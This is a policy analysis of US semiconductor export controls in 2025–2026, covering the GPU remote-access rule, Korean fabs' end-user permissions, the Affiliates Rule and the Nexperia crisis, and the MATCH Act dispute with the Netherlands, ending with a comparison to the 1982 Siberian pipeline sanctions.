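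Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS tried to prevent evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them. The rule has no de minimis threshold, so a covered American chip remains covered when it is put into a foreign-made server. The rule also applies if an operator takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

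BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the suppliers report the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as a monthly duty. Commerce threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence rules. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. However, a June 2026 order on two Anthropic models had already shown that Washington could cut off foreigners' access to models in another way.

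Unusually, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026). It came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, and just as Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping.

### How the host countries reacted

Singapore responded within hours. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that two ministries said they were studying the details and had "been engaging the relevant US authorities" on the rule's scope and implementation. Talks may have begun before publication, but a government that had helped shape the text would have little need to study it. The public comment period opened only when the rule took effect, and it runs until 19 January 2027. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, seems to have received advance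 notice at most, with consultation to follow.

The ministries avoided open criticism. They said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, and that they were exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. But the American exemption puts local operators at a disadvantage, because they need licences for chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can install in the same city without licences. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigation of suspected false declarations in server purchases, despite repeated requests.

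On 12 November, four days before the announcement, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expected the American measures to reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia, most of all in Malaysia (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026). This seems likely, since Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan.

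### Does ranking allies work?

Supporters of ranking countries argue that the risk of diversion differs between them and that controls should reflect this. Later events partly support this view. Eighteen months after BIS abandoned the caps, it imposed licence requirements on five countries, all from the former middle group. However, much of the Chinese activity in those countries was legal renting, which the caps would have limited only indirectly, by leaving fewer chips to rent.

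Tencent's deal exposes a weakness in the ranking, because Japan was in the top group and had no cap. A friendly government with good customs enforcement does not prevent a local company from renting chips to a Chinese one. The 2026 remote-access control covers Japan as well as Malaysia because it depends on who uses the chips. But it leaves the gap Tan had warned about, that Chinese companies might turn to data centres inside the United States if Washington closed only the foreign route. BIS has little power there because a domestic sale is not an export.

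The claim that ranking improves security has not really been tested. BIS dropped the rule eight months before the baseline security obligations were due, so no operator ran a data centre under them. The obligations might have worked, since access to hundreds of thousands of chips is a strong incentive to invest in guards and encryption.

The rule did cause resentment, and BIS cited the diplomatic damage when it withdrew it. The economic harm to Europe is easier to overstate. A Portuguese company could still have rented computing power in Spain, because the cap limited where chips were located, not which Europeans used them. But investors would have had a reason to build in Spain rather than Portugal. A company moving servers from Madrid to Lisbon would also have needed American permission, even though EU law treats this as movement within a single market. The 2026 rule names none of the 17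 EU members that had been outside the top group, which suggests that diversion through them was never Washington's main worry.

Critics also expect countries with poor access to American chips to buy from other suppliers, though this is mostly a future danger. Tan notes that Chinese companies have few AI chips to export, and Scott and Pan judged in 2026 that government purchasing that favours local suppliers over American ones was still "more a risk than a reality". Once Chinese supply improves, licensing costs could make Chinese chips more attractive, especially to operators in Southeast Asia that compete with exempt American companies.

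Much of the resentment came from ranking countries by their relationship with the United States, which a data-centre operator in Warsaw or Lisbon can do little about. In 2024, Belfield had proposed letting countries import the most advanced chips if an international agency certified their regulation of frontier AI. Any government willing to pass and enforce the necessary laws could qualify, but that includes China's, and the United States would have to let an outside body decide who gets American chips. Singapore's request for trusted access is more modest. BIS could grant it by extending the exemption for American companies to foreign operators that accept the same reporting and checks on their customers.

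## Korean chip factories in China and Nexperia: two US rules of 2025

In August and September 2025, BIS issued two rules based on company ownership. The first removed a privilege from Korean-owned factories in China. The second extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies, including Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands. American officials had spoken to the South Korean and Dutch governments beforehand. The Korean factories kept running, but the dispute over Nexperia stopped car production as far away as Mexico.

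### A permission without an end date

The American controls of October 2022 applied to advanced chip factories in China regardless of who owned them. Samsung and SK Hynix had large plants there, so BIS temporarily exempted the two companies. In 2023 it made them validated end-users (VEUs) under a programme dating from 2007.

Under the VEU programme, a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and other agencies vets the factory once and lists the items it may receive. Any supplier can then ship those items without a separate licence (BIS, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2025). The Korean permissions covered most American goods, software and technology for chip-making, and had no end date. In return, the companies had to meet security requirements and disclose certain information to the US government (Hawkins and Lee, *U.S. pulls TSMC’s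 waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*, 2025). TSMC had a similar permission for its plant in Nanjing.

The Korean companies depended on these plants far more than TSMC did. In the table, DRAM is the working memory of computers, and NAND is flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off.

| Factory | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | 35–40% |
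| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | about 40% |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND | about 20% |
| Nanjing | TSMC | Processors and other logic chips, 16-nanometre and older | about 3% of capacity |

Evertiq's *Samsung, SK Hynix lose US waiver on chip gear for China use* (2025) cites the Korea Economic Daily for the Korean figures. TrendForce puts Samsung's share slightly lower, at 30–35% for 2025. The Chinese plants make conventional memory rather than the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators, but AI data centres also need a lot of conventional memory. By December 2025 demand from data centres was driving up the price of conventional memory, so a stoppage in Wuxi or Xi'an would have worsened an existing shortage.

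### What Seoul knew in advance

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC that he wanted to cancel the permissions. Reuters' *US prepares action targeting allies’ chip plants in China, WSJ reports* (2025) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report, in which people involved in the discussions said the decision was not yet final.

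BIS announced the revocation on 29 August, four days after South Korea's president met Trump in Washington. South Korea's trade ministry said that American officials had briefed it in advance and that it had been in close contact with the Commerce Department about "possible adjustments to the VEU system" (The Korea Times' *US to make it harder for SK hynix, Samsung to make chips* (2025)). BIS did not ask for public comments, which US law does not require for export controls.

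Seoul therefore had about two months to make its case. BIS revoked the permissions anyway, so the briefing was closer to notification than consultation on the decision itself. But the revocation took effect only on 31 December, 120 days after publication, which gave Seoul time to influence what came next. On 1 September a ministry official told Asia Business Daily (*Government Begins Talks with U.S. on Restoring 'VEU'*) that the government wanted a full reversal but did not expect to get one easily. Failing that, it wanted faster reviews or a single approval for many pieces of equipment.

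BIS justified the change as fair treatment for American companies. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), pointed out that no US-owned factory in China had the same privilege. In memory chips this disadvantage was mostly theoretical, because Micron, the one large American producer, makes no wafers in China. A better argument for licences is that they let the US government decide how advanced the plants become. BIS intended to approve what the factories needed to keep running, but not capacity expansions or technology upgrades.

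BIS expected the change to add 1,000 licence applications a year, which would take 495 hours in total to fill in, or just under half an hour each. The companies were more worried about the wait for an answer, because an equipment delay of several weeks could stop a production line.

On 30 December 2025, the day before the permissions ran out, The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported that both Korean companies had received annual licences for 2026. *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025) reported that TSMC then announced an annual licence for Nanjing, under which its suppliers would not need individual licences. The licences limit quantities and have to be renewed every year, but they resemble the bundled approval that Seoul had named as its fallback. Korean lobbying probably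 helped, although BIS also had its own reason to avoid a thousand extra applications.

TSMC's case was less visible because BIS had never published the Nanjing permission in the Federal Register. BIS therefore had no public rule to amend, and the revocation became known through the company. Taiwan's economy ministry said the change would make the plant's operations less predictable but would not hurt the competitiveness of Taiwan's chip industry. Taipei had little reason for alarm, since the plant accounted for only 3% of TSMC's capacity.

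### Pressure to build in the United States

Washington was also using tariffs to push Korean and Taiwanese companies to build factories in America. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, exempted those for American data centres, and threatened a broader tariff later. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, expected little effect on Samsung and SK Hynix but warned that it was too early to feel safe (Financial News' *Yeo Han-koo says U.S. semiconductor proclamation will have limited impact* (2026)). The day after Trump's proclamation, Taiwan reached a trade deal with Washington that lowered the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, in exchange for $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees. A Taiwanese company building an American chip factory could import up to 2.5 times the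 planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times afterwards. Washington had already promised South Korea chip terms no worse than those of any comparable exporter. In December 2026 Washington was still hinting at high chip tariffs, according to Kwon (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*.

SK Hynix was planning such an investment. Its American subsidiary Solidigm wanted to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. To help pay for them, it hoped to produce more memory, and more advanced memory, in Dalian, which required licences for additional American tools. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attended the first meeting, where officials seemed excited about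 the plan. But by late October, Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to expand or upgrade Chinese capacity. Commerce did not formally refuse the licences. The Treasury, which would have had to waive its own restrictions on investment in China, waited to see what Commerce would do.

The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported on 4 December that Solidigm had abandoned the New York plan while the licences were still undecided. A spokesperson for the state's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path". Market conditions were also becoming less favourable to the project. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, TrendForce expected a surplus in 2027, and SK Hynix had put a planned US listing of Solidigm on hold in October.

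Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington wants Korean companies to invest in America while imposing heavy costs on their business in China. This fairly describes Solidigm's problem. But Kessler was applying the policy BIS had announced in August 2025, and an exception might have encouraged other companies to offer an American factory in exchange for permission to expand a Chinese one. The administration could have decided which goal mattered more before its officials spent three months refining applications with Solidigm.

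The policy is also hard to apply because memory makers cut costs by upgrading. NAND makers stack storage cells in layers, and more layers store more data on the same area of silicon. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, reports that Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant from about 200 layers to 286 and aims to process 40,000 wafers a month at the higher count by December 2027. Samsung says this complies with US rules and does not expand capacity. SK Hynix reportedly has approval to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian. BIS may therefore be allowing some upgrades in practice, though it has not published what the licences cover.

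If American limits hold the Korean plants back, a Chinese rival could take their customers. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) raised its share of China's NAND market from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. These figures show that a domestic supplier is ready to replace Korean output, but they don't prove that the licences caused the shift. Both Korean companies had annual approvals, and YMTC was improving its own products.

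On 9 December 2026 the companies were still waiting for their 2027 licences, much as they had been waiting a year earlier. In its defence bill, Congress was considering an exemption for existing foreign-owned plants, but only from the bill's new controls, so the companies would still need annual licences. Relations between Washington and Seoul survived the dispute, and the two governments had signed a technology agreement two months after the revocation.

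### The affiliates rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS tried to stop Chinese groups from using unlisted subsidiaries to get around the Entity List. Under its Affiliates Rule, if listed companies together own at least half of another company, directly or indirectly, that company faces the same restrictions (BIS, 2025). For example, the rule covers a business that is 30% owned by one listed company and 25% by another. BIS copied the approach from the Treasury's sanctions rules, according to Thompson Hine's *White House announces one year suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

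The rule makes evasion harder, but it also affects subsidiaries that operate in allied countries under allied law. A supplier has to trace a customer's owners through every layer before shipping. BIS put the rule into force immediately but exempted some transactions for 60 days.

### From an ownership rule to idle car factories

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents each. A modern car contains hundreds of them. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, has owned Nexperia since 2019. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but Nexperia was not listed and could keep buying American goods until the Affiliates Rule came into force.

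On 12 June 2025, American officials discussed the planned ownership test with the Dutch foreign ministry. They said Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to qualify for an exemption. An Amsterdam court disclosed this in October, when it published its judgment on the company.

On 30 September, a day after the American rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for up to a year, while normal production continued. Wingtech remained the owner, though newspapers called the order a seizure. Karremans said he feared that Nexperia's technology and production capacity would move to China, and he denied acting under American pressure.

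Nexperia's managers had meanwhile gone to the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that handles disputes inside companies. The court suspended Zhang on 1 October, and on 7 October it placed nearly all of Nexperia's shares under independent management. The court's main concern was a conflict of interest. Zhang had pushed Nexperia to order about $200 million of wafers from another company he controlled, although Nexperia needed only $70–80 million worth.

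Given the June conversation, the American rule very likely affected the timing. But the managers complained about Zhang's conduct, and the court had reasons to intervene that did not depend on Washington. The rule probably sped up a conflict that was already developing.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports of finished components from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The ban allowed Beijing to stop the sale of chips made in Europe, because Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but sent around 70% of its European output to Dongguan in southern China to be cut up, packaged and tested.

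Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. They can often find another supplier for such simple parts, but they must test and approve the replacement before putting it in a vehicle. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and reduced production in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, and the parts maker Bosch cut working hours at a German plant.

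On 26 October Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen disrupted the supply chain a second time when it stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese managers had not met their payment obligations. They had already told their staff to ignore instructions from Nijmegen. Even if Beijing lifted its ban, the Dongguan factory would eventually run out of European wafers.

### The suspensions of November 2025

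Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. After the meeting the White House announced that China would let shipments from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume, and Beijing began to grant exemptions for civilian uses. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for all countries, not just China, for a year from 10 November.

Washington had bigger reasons than Nexperia to suspend the rule. In the same talks, China suspended the export controls on rare earths and permanent magnets that it had announced on 9 October, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. Those controls threatened manufacturers in America and in nearly every allied country. The deal also determined when chips from a Dutch company would start shipping again, although the Dutch government had no part in it.

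Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called it a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force, so Zhang did not return and Wingtech did not regain control of its shares. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of the company. By then governments had withdrawn or relaxed all three measures, but the two halves of Nexperia were still in dispute.

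### What consultation could have prevented

More than three months before the crisis, American and Dutch officials had discussed who should run Nexperia and whether it could get an exemption. There is no sign that they worked out with Germany, Japan or Mexico what would happen if chips stopped leaving Dongguan.

Wider consultation could have reduced the shortages. Carmakers could have built up stocks of Nexperia's parts or approved substitutes over the summer. Nexperia could have started to shift work to its packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, though probably not enough to replace Dongguan in three months. BIS could have let Karremans choose when to act by delaying the rule for subsidiaries based in allied countries, or by giving Nexperia a temporary licence while the Dutch dealt with its management.

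Advance warning carries risks, however. Karremans worried that Wingtech would move technology and equipment out of Europe, and a rumour of the Dutch order would have given it a reason to hurry. Notice of the American rule would have allowed listed companies to stockpile or to reduce their stakes to 49%. Governments could have limited both risks by sharing the plans with only a few officials in the most exposed countries, and by asking carmakers about their stocks of simple chips without naming Nexperia.

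Coordination among allies would not have removed China's power over Nexperia's factory in Dongguan. China might have retaliated against any Dutch intervention, even without a US rule. The US and Dutch governments also could not have settled the dispute between Nexperia's European managers and its Chinese owner. Better preparation would have given carmakers more time, perhaps a few months, which is roughly how long the worst of the crisis lasted.

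South Korea's experience suggests that delaying a rule's effect can matter as much as early talks. Seoul did not change BIS's decision in August 2025, but the 120 days before it took effect gave officials time to design a replacement while the factories kept working. By contrast, the Affiliates Rule took effect immediately, and the Dutch order followed the next day. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing wanted to put pressure on The Hague but had no wish to stop Korean factories that employ Chinese workers and supply Chinese customers.

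### Nexperia and the affiliates rule in late 2026

A year after the suspensions, the dispute had moved mainly into the courts. In early November 2026, Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies in Amsterdam for $2 billion. It accuses them of building a separate, competing supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech rejects the claims and says the court-appointed managers discriminate against Chinese investors. A Dutch court also granted Nexperia an injunction to protect its intellectual property in the EU.

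On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stay out of Nexperia's daily business and withdraw some of its claims before a Chinese court. Penalties for disobeying could reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). Each side may therefore end up with judgments it can enforce only on its own territory. By then, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value since January.

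The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or a minority stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech claims that the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but the officials deny any plan to divide it.

The size of the stake matters because the Affiliates Rule may return. Its one-year suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reported that China extended the suspension of its own measures by two months at the same time, after a video call between the two governments. If the rule comes back unchanged and Wingtech is still on the Entity List, selling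 49% of Nexperia would leave the company restricted, because Wingtech would keep 51%. A new owner would need more than half to free it. Carmakers outside the Netherlands again depend on an American deadline that Washington is negotiating with Beijing, though this time their governments know the date.

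## The MATCH Act and the Dutch objection

After the 2023 understanding, ASML and Tokyo Electron could still supply many Chinese companies on the Entity List and maintain tools in advanced Chinese factories, while their American competitors needed licences for both. On 2 April 2026, members of the House and Senate introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to end this difference, through diplomacy if possible and US law if not. Its main sponsor in the House is Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors.

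BIS could already do most of what the bill requires. The MATCH Act would oblige it to act by a fixed date.

### The House committee's timetable

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 22 April. It gives the Commerce and State Departments 90 days from enactment to identify "key chokepoint" tools and the Chinese factories that warrant controls. A tool qualifies if China and other "countries of concern", such as Russia and Iran, do not make a comparable one in high volume. Because China has no commercially viable DUV machine, the departments could list nearly every lithography machine ASML sells. The factories include any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips and all plants of Chinese toolmakers. Existing plants that remain foreign-owned, such as SK Hynix's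 in Wuxi, are exempt.

The MATCH Act requires diplomacy to begin on the day of enactment, so for up to three months American officials would be asking allies to control items on a list that the United States had not finished. After 120 days, the departments would report to Congress on which allies had agreed and what incentives might persuade the others.

At the 240-day deadline, the departments must either certify that every allied country that makes chokepoint tools has matching controls or name the countries that do not. An ally's controls match if it requires licences for these tools throughout China and presumes denial, or has a policy with "the same practical effect". The Netherlands judges applications for older immersion machines case by case, which would probably not be enough.

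The bill would require Commerce to extend US controls to tools exported from any country listed as lacking matching controls. It sets the de minimis threshold at zero and also covers any machine containing a chip "presumptively" made using American technology, so nearly all Dutch and Japanese tools would be covered. BIS would send is-informed letters to the toolmakers' chief executives, setting out their obligations and the penalties.

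Commerce can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy agree. Once an ally has complied, the departments may, but need not, lift the US controls on its exports. If they find that the ally has weakened its own controls, including through how it handles licence applications, they must reimpose the US controls within 60 days. American officials would therefore have to keep monitoring Dutch licensing decisions. The act expires after five years.

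One ally's refusal to adopt matching rules could also affect the others. The committee's text limits the export controls to countries without such rules, but its servicing clause has no such limit. Read literally, the clause would require Dutch engineers to get US licences even if Japan were the only country to refuse.

### Which version is live

The bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), was stricter and faster.

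| | As introduced, 2 April | House committee, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Sales to listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing in listed factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no clear policy |
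| Immersion DUV machines | All, regardless of precision | Covered by reference to export classifications |
| Chinese companies | Names Huawei and Hua Hong, and covers their partners | Drops both names, but still covers their advanced factories |

The committee left the servicing standard vague. Its text requires the departments to certify each year that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard". The phrase could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or only that American and allied officials use the same test.

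In June, Baumgartner offered the bill as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240-day deadline and the 60-day extension. It also required the departments to consult allies on which tools and factories to list, and let them send some findings to Congress confidentially so that an ally could cooperate without much publicity.

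The Senate took up the bill in the same way. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported that it was set to join the Senate's defence bill. By late August it was in the Senate version, and three conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep it in the final law, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

The current version of the MATCH Act is in the final defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), released on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under Biden, called this version softer than the original but said it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical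 tools that companies can currently export to China.

Four days earlier, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators had agreed to require US permission for servicing. The House committee's April version would have banned it. Faisal gives allies 150 days, the figure in the bill as introduced. Much of the press has used that number since April, so it may be left over from the original text. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, for example, a 150-day deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 17 August.

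A government that wants to act can meet either deadline. The Dutch took almost eleven months to write their first order, but their next update took effect only about four months after the American rules of December 2024.

### An example: repairing a machine in Shanghai

Suppose a Chinese engineer employed by ASML visits a SMIC factory in Shanghai that makes 7-nanometre chips. One of the factory's immersion machines, an NXT:1980i, no longer aligns layers accurately. The table compares today's rules with the House committee's text.

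| Job | Today | If The Hague adopts matching controls | If The Hague refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating the machine | No licence | Dutch licence | US licence |
| Getting advice by video from a Dutch colleague in Veldhoven | No licence | Dutch licence | US licence |
| Fitting a Dutch part specially designed for the machine | Dutch licence, decided case by case | Dutch licence, presumption of denial | US prohibition |
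| Fitting an American-made part | US licence, presumption of denial | US licence, presumption of denial | US licence, presumption of denial |

If the engineer or the colleague in Veldhoven were American, they would already need a US licence for the first two jobs. The bill would extend that requirement to everyone. Its definition of servicing covers almost any help with a machine, in person or remote, including software updates, training and maintenance advice.

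BIS needs a legal basis for regulating a Chinese citizen who works in China as an engineer for ASML, a Dutch company. The bill cites General Prohibition 10, a US rule that forbids anyone to service an item under US jurisdiction if they know that its export violated, or is about to violate, US rules. BIS could issue an interpretation applying this rule to machines in restricted factories. BIS would have little chance of catching the engineer, but it could punish ASML.

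The American servicing rule currently applies to plants that make advanced chips. Under the committee's text, the bill's countrywide controls would require a licence to service a chokepoint tool in any Chinese-owned factory, including one that makes simple chips for cars.

### How long could Chinese factories run without foreign servicing?

An immersion machine stops working once it needs a part that nobody in China can make. But a factory with 20 of them can take one apart to repair the others and lose only 5% of its lithography capacity.

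Earlier American withdrawals have had mixed results. In late 2018, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory maker, and the company stalled before reaching volume production. In October 2022 they withdrew from YMTC, which had been running for years. YMTC kept producing and is now the largest supplier in China's NAND market. Its own staff already knew the machines, and it could still get help from ASML and Tokyo Electron. No large Chinese factory has had to manage without American, Dutch and Japanese support at the same time.

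If ASML stopped calibrating its machines and supplying parts, SMIC's 7-nanometre lines would probably suffer first. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, and small alignment errors add up. Output of working chips from these lines could fall noticeably within months. Factories that make older chips tolerate larger errors and might run for several years, with more breakdowns. These are rough estimates, since neither ASML nor its Chinese customers publish failure rates or stocks of spare parts.

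The deadline gives Chinese factories five to ten months to prepare. They could stockpile parts and hire ASML's local engineers, who do most of the routine work. The committee recognises the danger of stockpiling in its text, but requires the departments to describe countermeasures only if they want the 60-day extension. A licensing system might weaken the controls less than a complete ban, because ASML would have a reason to keep employing its local engineers.

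### The sponsors' case

The sponsors want foreign toolmakers to face the same restrictions as American ones. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Baumgartner's office, Congressman Rich McCormick says the bill would make sure allies "stand shoulder-to-shoulder with us". The committee's text also forbids Commerce from using the extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

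This argument is stronger for Tokyo Electron than for ASML, because Tokyo Electron can take orders that American companies have to refuse. Restricting ASML's machines might slow Chinese chip-making, but it would not return any lost lithography sales to an American company.

The sponsors also have reason to doubt that diplomacy without a deadline will work. The servicing gap remains more than three years after the 2023 understanding, and the Trump administration has not pressed hard to close it. According to ChinaTalk, BIS updated its chip controls every year from October 2022 but has made no substantive update since December 2024. The bill is therefore partly meant to stop the administration from putting off the issue for the sake of its talks with Beijing.

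CNAS, a Washington think tank that supports the bill, argues (2026) that allies who share the concern about China face a coordination problem because none of them wants to give up the Chinese market first. A common deadline could help, because a Dutch minister could assure ASML that Tokyo Electron would face the same limits on the same day. But this assumes that the Dutch government wants the stricter controls and only fears acting alone. Its public statements suggest that it wants to keep deciding case by case.

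### The objections from The Hague and Brussels

The Dutch government objects to Congress setting the terms of restrictions on chip tools, not to the restrictions as such, and it has tightened its own controls three times since 2023. In November 2026 it formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026)). It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026)). A week later the cabinet said that the Netherlands would not be dictated to (ANP's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026)). Parliament also backed ASML.

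The European Commission takes a similar position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them unilaterally. The bill does require talks, and the Dutch could influence how they write their controls and, under Baumgartner's June amendment, which tools are on the list. But if they kept selling a listed tool to China, they would trigger US controls.

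ASML told investors that China would account for about 20% of its revenue in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from the act at up to $9 billion, citing the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. That would be close to all of ASML's revenue from China, so it is a worst case in which the company loses its sales of older machines and its service business as well. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in September 2024 that the American-led restrictions were becoming more economically motivated and harder to justify on national security grounds.

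Complying would cost less now than in 2024, when China accounted for 36% of ASML's revenue. But the Dutch must also consider retaliation. Beijing has denounced the bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). When the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia, China blocked the company's chips within days. If the Dutch government adopted controls to satisfy the MATCH Act, it would again be the one issuing the order and could face a similar response.

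By late June, Dutch ministers had made two trips to Washington in a short period to lobby in person, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left talks with his American counterpart mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Their lobbying may have helped soften the servicing rules and lengthen the committee's deadline, but the committee made those changes less than three weeks after the bill was introduced, and Congress has not explained them.

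### American chip sales to China

Washington has meanwhile been loosening some of its own controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier US limits. It allowed them that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for 25%. The H200 is as fast as the H100, which BIS had restricted since 2022, and has more memory.

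American sales of finished AI chips to China weaken the US case in The Hague. The Dutch would have to refuse to supply Chinese factories with spare parts while the US government took a share of the proceeds from those sales. Administration officials have defended chip sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and the Dutch could make the same argument for selling ASML's machines.

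But selling a chip is less consequential than selling a machine that makes chips, because an accelerator is outdated after a few years, while a lithography machine can print chips for decades. An American official could therefore allow sales of the H200 and oppose the sale of an immersion machine without contradiction.

Congress is also trying to limit the chip sales that the administration can approve. The same defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. According to Faisal, it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. But BIS could still approve H200 sales case by case, so the administration keeps the kind of discretion over exports that it wants the Dutch to give up. Few H200s may reach China for now, because Nvidia has stopped selling them under its licences.

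### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

The United States has tried to control European exports to a rival before. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviets were building a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, and European companies had contracts to supply turbines based on General Electric technology. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence.

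European governments refused to cooperate. France and Britain ordered companies to honour their contracts. In September a court in The Hague ruled that the American ban did not excuse Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, from delivering equipment meant for the Soviet Union. Washington punished several European companies by cutting off their access to American goods and technology. Europeans also complained that Reagan was still selling American grain to the Soviets, much as critics now point to sales of the H200. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, after less than five months, and the pipeline went ahead.

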